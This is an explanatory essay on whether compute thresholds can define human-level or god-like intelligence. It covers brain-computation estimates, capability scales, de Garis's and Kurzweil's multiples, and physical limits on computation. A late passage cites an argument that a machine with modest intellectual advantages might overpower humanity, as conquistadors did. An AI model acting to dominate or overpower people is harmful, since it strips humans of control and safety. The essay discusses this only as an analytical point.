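# Computational thresholds for superhuman intelligence, and whether brain computation separates humans from other animals

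## What a compute threshold claims

Some writers on artificial intelligence define levels of intelligence by amounts of computation. They estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs, treat that number as the mark of human-level intelligence, and place superhuman or even "god-like" intelligence at an enormous multiple of it. The figure 10¹⁶ operations per second recurs in this literature. A compute threshold is a number used in this way, so that any system whose computation exceeds it is put in a higher class.

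People who propose such thresholds usually have computers in mind, but they take the number from the human brain, so the thresholds can also be applied to other animals. An elephant's brain weighs at least three times as much as a human's, and a chimpanzee's about a third as much. Suppose computation is proportional to brain mass. The elephant then performs about 3×10¹⁶ operations per second and counts as superhuman. The chimpanzee, at about 3×10¹⁵, falls below human level by only a factor of three, a small gap on a scale whose top class is many powers of ten higher. Few people would accept either result. To work out what has gone wrong, it helps to know what the units mean and what the person who set the threshold was claiming.

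### Operations, rates and totals

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can implement and that the analyst treats as basic. A programmer treats adding two numbers as one operation, while a chip designer treats it as a long series of simpler logic operations, so "10¹⁶ operations" has no fixed meaning until someone names the unit.

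The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that the computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) counts in petaFLOP, or units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. In practice people apply the term loosely. In the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, the figures for some older models are counts of integer operations instead, according to its *Estimation* page. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* says that machine-learning researchers and futurists often use the word for very low-precision arithmetic. These differences matter little when two quantities differ by a factor of 10¹⁰, but they could matter when a threshold has to separate a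 human from a chimpanzee.

A worse confusion is between FLOP, an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took very roughly 10²³ FLOP. A brain working at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would need ten million seconds, a little under four months, to perform that many operations. By the age of twenty, it would have performed more than 10²⁴. People have mistakenly concluded that GPT-3 used ten million times as much computation as a brain because they compared the training total with the brain's rate per second.

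Machines also have two compute totals that are easy to confuse. Training compute is all the computation used to produce the system, and running compute is what the finished system uses each time it works. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A threshold in operations per second concerns running compute. Anyone comparing training runs with brains also needs a total for the brain, and has to decide whether it covers a childhood, a lifetime, or the evolution that shaped the brain.

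### From nerve cells to a number

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron fires a spike along a fibre when the voltage across its membrane reaches a certain level. At the end of the fibre, the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. This junction is called a synapse. Carlsmith's shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, puts the human brain at roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

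Most estimates of brain computation multiply three things:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached 10¹⁶ this way in 1989, as Carlsmith recounts, by multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by about ten impulses per second and counting each impulse as one "synapse operation". A year later the engineer Carver Mead also arrived at 10¹⁶, in units he called "complex operations". Mead started from 10¹⁶ synapses and ten pulses a second, which should give 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith notes that something in the calculation appears to be wrong. It isn't clear that the two units are equivalent, and neither is a FLOP.

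Biologists can in principle measure the number of synapses and the firing rate, though not easily. Carlsmith thinks 0.1 to 1 spike per second is more plausible than Merkle's ten. The number of operations per spike depends instead on how detailed a model of the synapse the analyst thinks necessary, and Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP. He is estimating how fast a computer would have to work to do the tasks a brain does, not supposing that neurons perform floating-point arithmetic. The phrase "brain-compute estimate" is best understood in this sense, even when writers say more loosely that the brain "performs" so many operations. For the elephant, multiplying out synapses and firing rates might give quite a different number from estimating how much computation would reproduce everything the animal can do.

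### Drawing the line by capability instead

The main alternative is a capability threshold, which is set by what a system can do, whatever computation it uses. A widely cited version, from researchers at Google DeepMind, is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI". It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades general systems separately from narrow ones, which are built for one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The scale has five levels, plus a Level 0 for tools without AI, such as calculators.

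| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa (voice assistants) | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (grammar checking) | None |
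| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some.

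The first of the paper's six principles is to look at capabilities rather than processes. The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that the paper cites, in Mark Gubrud's 1997 article on military technology, required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Morris and colleagues drop that requirement. They take the success of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as a sign that AGI need not meet any brain-based benchmark, since transformers do not learn in a human-like way. On this view, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess whether it runs on a phone or a supercomputer.

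The ratings in the last column are three years old and describe models that their makers have since replaced. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57% on a different capability measure, which covers ten cognitive domains. A capability scale at least lets researchers update ratings without revising an estimate of the brain's computation.

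Capability thresholds have chosen numbers in them too. Morris and colleagues propose no actual test, and they decline to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, beyond guessing that it will be very high and probably not 100%. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is more exact. It sorts tasks into families and, for each family, takes the difference between the AI system's average quality and that of a group of human experts, then divides by the standard error of that difference. The system counts as superhuman in the family when the result, *m*, reaches a cut-off, for example 2:

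*m* = (mean quality of the system − mean quality of the experts) ÷ (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences and *n* is the number of tasks. Because *n* is under a square root in the denominator, a longer test lowers the average advantage needed to pass. An average advantage of only a tenth of *s* gives *m* = 1 on a hundred tasks and *m* = 2 on four hundred. The cut-off therefore sets how sure the testers must be that the system is better than the experts, but not how much better it has to be.

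An elephant would fail almost any test built from mathematics and essay writing. Whether such a test is fair to the elephant depends on the choice of tasks, so a more exact count of synapses would not settle the question.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

Someone who ties a capability to a number of operations per second may be making one of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the number is necessary, meaning that no system with less computation has the capability. The second is that the number is sufficient, meaning that any system with that much computation has the capability. The third is only that computation and capability are correlated, meaning that systems with more computation tend to be more capable.

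Falling below a compute threshold shows that an animal such as the chimpanzee lacks a capability only if the capability requires at least that much compute, and evidence from the human brain is poorly suited to showing this. Carlsmith compares the brain to the only bridge across a river, built with 100,000 bricks. The bridge shows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer, and counting the bricks won't reveal how few. Similarly, the human brain is one example of a system that does what humans do, and it sets no lower limit. However, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's computation would be some guide to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

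Carlsmith's study is mostly about sufficiency. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the human brain does, *given the right software*. Without that condition the claim is plainly false. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, forty times the 10¹⁶ threshold, and nobody thought it was a mind of any kind. A machine also needs enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move information to its processors. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

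These conditions are a problem for anyone who wants to use the threshold to classify animals. A defender can say that the elephant's brain has the operations but not the right "software", meaning that it is organised differently. That may well be true, but then the elephant and the human are separated by how their brains are organised, rather than by the operation count, as the defender intended.

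Correlation is the easiest of the three claims to support, at least for machines. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* states that models trained on more compute perform better and have more advanced capabilities. This concerns total training compute, not operations per second, and it compares machine-learning models only with one another. Showing that the same holds across species, or between a brain and a chip, would take separate evidence. Even a strong correlation does not determine where a threshold belongs, so anyone who puts it at 10¹⁶ rather than 10¹⁵ needs some other reason.

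### What "arbitrary" can mean

Critics often call compute thresholds arbitrary, and the word covers at least three complaints.

Nobody knows precisely how much computation the human brain performs. Published estimates differ by many powers of ten, and a threshold expressed in brain-equivalents (a quantity of computation divided by one such estimate) is just as uncertain. If the human figure moves from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, then "a million brains" moves from 10²¹ to 10²³. Better neuroscience could reduce this uncertainty but perhaps not remove it, because "equivalent to the brain" is ambiguous. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, a question he considers ill-posed until someone says what the answer is for. "Equivalent to the brain" might mean enough computation to do the same tasks by any method, enough to do them in a brain-like way, or enough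 for a system that engineers could realistically find and train. The brain-like version also needs a standard for how brain-like is enough, and Carlsmith doubts that any non-arbitrary standard yields a single number.

A different objection is that another measure would rank the candidates differently. The human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but makes up only about 10% of its mass. Comparing brains by neuron count therefore mostly compares cerebellums, while comparing them by mass mostly compares everything else. Ranking by memory or communication speed might give yet another order. More precise data cannot settle this, because two researchers could agree on every cell count in an elephant and a human and still disagree about which brain ranks first if they disagree about which quantity matters.

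The remaining objection is that crossing the threshold changes little. A system at 1.1×10¹⁶ operations per second may differ from one at 0.9×10¹⁶ only in finishing slightly sooner. The same objection applies to systems far above the threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as, at minimum, many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, each much more capable than the top human expert. More operations per second can directly provide more AGIs and faster ones, but anyone who sets a compute threshold is assuming that they also make each system more capable.

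Capability thresholds are open to this complaint as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has "no clear finish line", since an AI system can excel at some tasks while doing badly at others, and the various abilities will not arrive together. It proposes watching for particular dangerous abilities instead, such as expert-level virology. A threshold can still be useful where nothing changes sharply, as a voting age is, provided that nobody takes it as evidence of a sharp change. But people who call a multiple of the brain's computation god-like usually want more than an administrative convenience, so they need a real change in kind at or near their number. Even a very sharp gap between chimpanzees and humans would not be enough to show such a change, because the gap might come from how the two brains are wired rather than how fast they compute.

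## Definitions of god-like intelligence from physics and multiples of the brain

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium and China, went further than most writers in tying the word "godlike" to a number. He coined "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence, and he predicts that a war over whether to build one will kill billions of people. He argues that such machines are possible mainly from a short calculation.

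### De Garis's calculation

In 2008, de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, gave the brain 10¹¹ neurons, each with connections to about 10⁴ others, and a maximum of about 10 bits per second at each connection:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses per neuron × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second

De Garis uses the same arithmetic as Merkle, except that he counts each signal at a synapse as one bit. He also uses "bits per second" and "bit flips per second" interchangeably, although a signal crossing a synapse and a memory cell switching from 0 to 1 are different events.

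For the machine, de Garis extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores one bit. He expected this by about 2020, and no commercial chip has come close. An object small enough to hold in the hand contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, then the object performs:

10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ bit flips per second

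De Garis rounds this up to 10⁴⁰ for a hand-held machine and gives 10⁵² for one the size of an asteroid. These figures are 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ times the brain's 10¹⁶.

De Garis introduces this as a proof that artilects will have "mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level", but he derives only a ratio between two switching rates. Most of that ratio comes from speed. The hand-held object has about 10⁹ times as many atoms as the brain has synapses, while each atom switches 10¹⁴ times as often as a synapse signals.

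### The asteroid's atoms

Seven years earlier, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) had given the asteroid 10⁵⁵ bit flips per second, but the essay's own numbers give 10⁵¹, ten thousand times less. De Garis states that an asteroid hundreds of kilometres across can contain a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) atoms and that each bit switches in a femtosecond, which is 10¹⁵ flips per second for each bit.

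A second atom count probably explains the difference. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book manuscript from the same year that shares its title with the later paper, puts 10⁴⁰ atoms in an asteroid, and 10⁴⁰ × 10¹⁵ is exactly 10⁵⁵. The 2008 paper gives no atom count for the asteroid, but its figure of 10⁵² implies 10³⁷ atoms.

All three counts are too low for a body hundreds of kilometres across. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. At a typical rock density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, an asteroid 200 kilometres across has a mass of about 10¹⁹ kilograms and contains about 10⁴⁴ atoms. De Garis's 10³⁶ atoms would make a rock about 400 metres across. With 10⁴⁴ atoms, the asteroid would perform 10⁵⁹ bit flips per second.

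So the asteroid's figure could be anything from 10⁵¹ to 10⁵⁹, and de Garis would presumably call the machine godlike at either end. The corrections don't undermine his argument, because it depends only on the number being enormous. But this also means the figure isn't a threshold, since a threshold's exact value would matter.

In the manuscript, De Garis also counts brain-equivalents by memory. He allows a trillion bits to simulate one neuron, which he says may be overkill, and takes the brain to have 10¹⁰ neurons. A brain then needs 10²² bits, so an asteroid with 10⁴⁰ bits holds 10¹⁸ brain-equivalents. Counting by speed, in bit flips, gives 10³⁹ for the same asteroid, which is 10²¹ times as many.

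He then suggests that even these figures are far too small, because a quantum computer with *N* bits can process 2ᴺ states at once, and for the asteroid *N* would be 10⁴⁰. This overstates what quantum computers do. Reading out the memory gives only one result, so quantum computers have an advantage only on problems with a suitable structure.

### Where god-likeness begins

In the manuscript, de Garis contrasts artilects with machines two or ten times smarter than humans, so a factor of ten is presumably too small. He thinks a factor of 10²⁴ is enough, but he doesn't say where in the 23 powers of ten between them a machine becomes godlike, or whether there is a definite threshold.

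De Garis suggests that artilects might regard humans as humans regard a mosquito, which people swat without a thought. A small insect has roughly 10⁵ neurons. If its neurons had as many synapses as a human's and signalled as often, his formula would give it 10¹⁰ bits per second, a millionth of the human figure. A factor of 10⁶ would then be enough to explain the swatting, and it is unclear what difference the remaining factor of 10¹⁸ between humans and artilects would make.

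In the 2008 paper, he also says a machine could be "truly godlike" only if it can be made intelligent, using principles from neuroscience. He notes that the best supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ bits per second but were far from intelligent by human standards. In the 2001 essay, he calls speed and size "prerequisites" that do not automatically amount to intelligence. He treats the operations as necessary and leaves to future research whether they are sufficient.

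His colleagues had accused him of assuming that a machine needs only memory and speed to be intelligent. He replies in the manuscript that intelligence can be built from molecules, because nature already assembles them into intelligent babies, and that molecule-sized robots will eventually let scientists see how brains produce it. He then expects an "intelligence theory", in which researchers would plot people's IQ against features of their brains, such as the number of connections per neuron in certain regions, and extrapolate from the trend.

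I think the first half of this is reasonable, but the second half is much weaker.

A baby shows that matter can have human-level intelligence. People's brains differ only within a tiny range, and a trend within that range may not continue for another 24 powers of ten. De Garis also expects the theory to explain why humans are smarter than apes, which suggests that he does not think the bit rate already explains it.

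### Kurzweil's billion and other multiples

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, does tie the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, to a particular multiple. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he dates it to 2045. The research group AI Impacts sets out his reasoning step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, when he expects the world to spend 10¹² dollars a year on computing. New hardware would then add 10²⁶ computations per second every year. He gives the same total for all living humans, equivalent to ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's new hardware would provide 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

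Kurzweil says the early 2030s will not be the singularity, because intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billionfold increase should transform society if adding the equivalent of all human intelligence every year did not. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. The group also notes that Kurzweil compares the human total with the hardware made in one year, although his conclusion is about all existing hardware.

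The choice of multiple has little effect on his date for the singularity. On his figures, the computation that a thousand dollars buys grows by nine powers of ten in about fifteen years or less, so each power of ten takes under two years. Choosing a million instead of a billion would make the singularity come about five years earlier. Errors in the brain estimate therefore change the forecast little, but the date also provides no evidence for a billion over a million.

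Like de Garis, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expects scientists to learn the brain's software by reverse engineering, and he thinks their understanding is growing exponentially.

Other sources give multiples with less supporting arithmetic. According to the publisher's text for a later book by Kurzweil, people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. Fortune (2024) reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, foresees superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. A chapter on The Kurzweil Library's website predicts that the machine portion of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century.

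| Source | Multiple | Multiple of what |
|---|---|---|
| Son, in Fortune | 10⁴ | The most intelligent person, with no unit |
| Kurzweil, later book | 10⁶ | People's present intelligence, with no unit |
| Kurzweil's singularity, in AI Impacts | 10⁹ | All living humans, in computations per second |
| Kurzweil's end of century, in The Kurzweil Library | About 10²⁴ | Unaided human intelligence |
| de Garis, hand-held machine | 10²⁴ | One brain, in bit flips per second |
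| de Garis, asteroid | 10³⁶ | One brain, in bit flips per second |

The definitions also use different baselines. Kurzweil's factor of a billion applies to the brains of ten billion people combined, so it equals 10¹⁹ single brains. Son's "smarter" may not refer to the number of operations at all.

### Brain-equivalents for a whole civilisation

A more careful use of the same brain figure comes from Sachin Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they command: a planet's supply of starlight for Type I, a star's whole output for Type II and a galaxy's for Type III. Sharma asks how much computation each could support:

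*C* = *f* × *P* × *η*

Here *P* is the civilisation's power in watts, *f* is the fraction it spends on computing, and *η* is the number of operations it gets from each joule of energy. Sharma takes *η* to be 10¹² FLOP per joule, a rough figure for working AI hardware in 2026, and divides *C* by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to get brain-equivalents. If a civilisation spends all its power on computing, the results are:

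| Civilisation | Power (watts) | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth in 2025 | 2×10¹³ | 2×10²⁵ | 2×10⁹ |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10¹² |
| Type II | 3.8×10²⁶ | 3.8×10³⁸ | 3.8×10²² |
| Type III | 4×10³⁷ | 4×10⁴⁹ | 4×10³³ |

Sharma describes the brain-equivalent as a rough yardstick and warns against reading it as a claim about minds. The brain figure alone makes every entry in the last column uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way. He estimates that the machine-learning hardware running in 2024 amounted to between 10⁵ and 10⁷ brain-equivalents, and he calls this a ceiling on physical capacity.

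It is hard to use the brain-equivalent only as a unit of measurement, though. Sharma writes of "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant" for a Type I civilisation that spends 1% of its power on computing, and counting minds this way has ethical consequences that a unit of measurement should not settle. He also says at one point that Earth already supplies "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents, which is above the top of his own range.

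Sharma's hardware figures also provide a useful check on Son's multiple. He lists a 2026 accelerator chip at about 5×10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second, equal to five brains at 10¹⁶ each. Two thousand such chips would equal 10,000 brains. That is a small installation by current standards, so if "10,000 times smarter" meant 10,000 times the operations, the prediction would be easy to meet.

Under Sharma's assumptions, 3.8×10³⁸ FLOP/s requires the full power output of a star. De Garis expects a handheld object to perform 10⁴⁰ bit flips per second. A FLOP involves many bit flips, so these are roughly comparable amounts of computation. The two writers disagree about how much energy a computation needs.

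### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Information that does not move to another part of the computer's memory must end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) calculates that this is 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times the minimum.

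Suppose that de Garis's hand-held machine erased one bit with every flip. It would need at least:

10⁴⁰ bits per second × 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 2.9×10¹⁹ watts

That is over a million times the power humanity uses. A machine limited to the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7×10²¹ bits per second at room temperature, which is about 700,000 times de Garis's brain figure but far short of 10²⁴ times.

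De Garis says that such dense circuits would explode if engineers built them in the ordinary way. His solution is reversible computing. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible input pairs produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate, such as the Fredkin gate with three inputs and three outputs, keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to its starting state without erasing the intermediate steps, though this takes about twice as long.

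Lloyd confirms that any computation can in principle work this way without giving off heat. In practice, computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit. If the hand-held machine, which is about the size of an orange, made only one error in every 10¹⁰ flips, it would have to erase 10³⁰ bits per second. At room temperature, that would release about three gigawatts of heat, equal to the electrical output of several large power stations. De Garis's "heatless" computer would need to be far more reliable than this to be cool enough to hold.

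### Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit, but there is also a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least *πħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most:

operations per second = 2*E* ÷ *πħ*

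Lloyd calculates the maximum computing speed of a kilogram of matter by converting its entire mass into energy using *E* = *mc*². This gives 9×10¹⁶ joules and a limit of 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the limit, because each component then works proportionately more slowly.

Lloyd calls this machine the "ultimate laptop" and doubts that anyone could build it. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. To remove errors, it would have to give off about 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, from a volume of one litre. Even then, it could tolerate no more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations.

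He also considers a kilogram of matter that stays ordinary matter. If each of its 10²⁵ nuclei stores a bit and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second, the same as de Garis's figure for a hand-held machine. De Garis's number is therefore physically sensible for a kilogram, whether or not such a machine would be "godlike". Getting information in and out would still be a problem, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second takes thousands of years.

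### How much faster transistors are than neurons

Current hardware already has some speed advantage over the brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which it says fire at most about a hundred times a second. Transistors are therefore at least 10⁷ times faster. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of each spike, a machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

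The thousand is a guess, though the page describes it as generous. It covers the steps needed to represent a spike and its effects, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. The page reports no known consensus on how long that computation is, but says it would be surprising if it needed well over a thousand steps in series. Only the longest chain of steps that must happen in order matters here, because steps that happen in parallel add no delay.

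De Garis arrives at a factor of a million by comparing the speeds of nerve and electronic signals. Nerve signals move at hundreds of metres per second at most, and electronic signals at close to 300 million. He calculates that an artilect with merely human intelligence could do the work of a four-year PhD in 30 seconds. He says it could finish in picoseconds or less if it spread its thinking over the whole asteroid.

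The 30-second figure follows from his assumptions, but the picosecond figure cannot be right. Light travels about a third of a millimetre in a picosecond and needs two-thirds of a millisecond to cross an asteroid 200 kilometres wide. No thought that uses the whole asteroid could finish sooner than that. Takahashi notes more generally that the distance between a machine's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond. A very large machine can still do many things at once.

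The PhD example also assumes a mind that can already earn a PhD. Speed multiplies existing ability, so a very fast animal mind might still never earn one.

### What more operations would buy

The physical evidence shows fairly firmly that the brain is far below the limits of computation. Known physical laws would allow a kilogram of ordinary matter to perform about 10²⁴ times as many operations as de Garis attributes to the brain. But none of these calculations shows what abilities the extra operations would produce.

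A high rate of operations is not enough for intelligence, as an example from Lloyd shows. He treats a collision between two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator as a computation that performs about 10⁴ operations in 10⁻²⁵ seconds. That is 10²⁹ operations per second, ten trillion times de Garis's figure for the brain, yet Lloyd notes that nobody expects to do word processing on it. A defender of thresholds could reply that only useful operations should count. That seems right, but it requires a definition of "useful", which the physics does not provide.

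Useful operations can also bring small returns. Takahashi points out that for many problems the required computation grows much faster than the size of the problem, sometimes exponentially, so more computing power often brings only logarithmic gains. For example, a planner that checks every combination of ten options at each step could look 24 steps further ahead with 10²⁴ times the computation. If the required computation grows as the cube of the problem's size, the same multiple allows a problem 10⁸ times larger. The value of a "trillion trillion" thus depends heavily on the task and the method, and a cleverer method might achieve more than the extra hardware.

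*If Anyone Builds It* argues that modest intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a group that dominated others without any great difference in brain size or structure. If that is right, a machine might overpower humanity with far less than 10²⁴ times the brain's computation. As far as anyone knows, the conquistadors' brains also performed about the same number of operations per second as those of the people they conquered.

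## Estimates of how much the human brain computes

De Garis and Kurzweil both put the human brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Other published estimates vary so widely, from 10¹² to 10²⁸, largely because they are estimates of different things. For example, a program that does everything a person can do might need far less computation than a faithful copy of a person's brain.

Carlsmith groups the estimates by four methods. The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from the amount of signalling between neurons.

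### Scaling up from the retina

The best-known functional estimate comes from a roboticist, Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. The retina is a paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, and it sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one patch of the image, which Moravec treats as the detection of an edge or a movement. He estimates that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes:

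10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimates that the retina does the equivalent of a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he multiplies by 100,000 and gets 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The multiplier from retina to brain is easy to dispute. Moravec estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and the retina 10⁸, so scaling by neurons instead of volume gives a factor of only 1,000 and a brain estimate of 10¹². Carlsmith also considered mass, synapses and energy use as bases for scaling. Open Philanthropy's summary of his work gives multipliers between 10³ and 10⁶, which would put Moravec's estimate between 10¹² and 10¹⁵.

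The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adjust to different lighting. Artificial neural networks trained to predict the retina's output use far more computation, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate. Scaling this up with the same multipliers gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. These networks may use much more computation than the task requires, since nobody designed them to be as small as possible. The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain, because it is more specialised and changes less with experience.

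Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, without modelling the individual neurons. Spread over 10¹¹ neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace with a person takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work, and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and a hundred times more computation:

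10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

His more extreme guesses give results ranging from 10¹³ to about 3×10¹⁷. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and the visual cortex does much besides classifying images. The calculation still provides a weak check on the other methods, because only quite pessimistic guesses put the result well above 10¹⁷.

### Counting signals at synapses

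The mechanistic method is the synapse multiplication that Merkle and de Garis used, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. His low and high inputs are:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith differs most from earlier writers on the firing rate, which some of them assumed was 100 spikes per second or more. Spikes use energy, and Lennie (2003), whom Carlsmith cites, used this to estimate that neurons in the cerebral cortex average only 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. One estimate is that over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers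 could easily miss them.

At Carlsmith's firing rates, de Garis's 10¹⁵ synapses carry only 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. This lowers the usual threshold of 10¹⁶ by a factor of ten to a hundred, before accounting for how much computation each signal represents.

The lowest estimate of the computation per signal is one addition. A spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can model this by adding one number to another. The number doesn't need to be very precise. Several studies suggest that a synapse has few distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be enough, compared with 32 for a standard FLOP.

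A more realistic model would include how the effect of a spike builds up and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith's upper figure is 100, to allow for other complications. In one estimate, Kurzweil used 1,000 calculations per spike to cover interactions between signals within a neuron. That gave him an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

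The formula also includes no computation for silent synapses. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update may take several operations.

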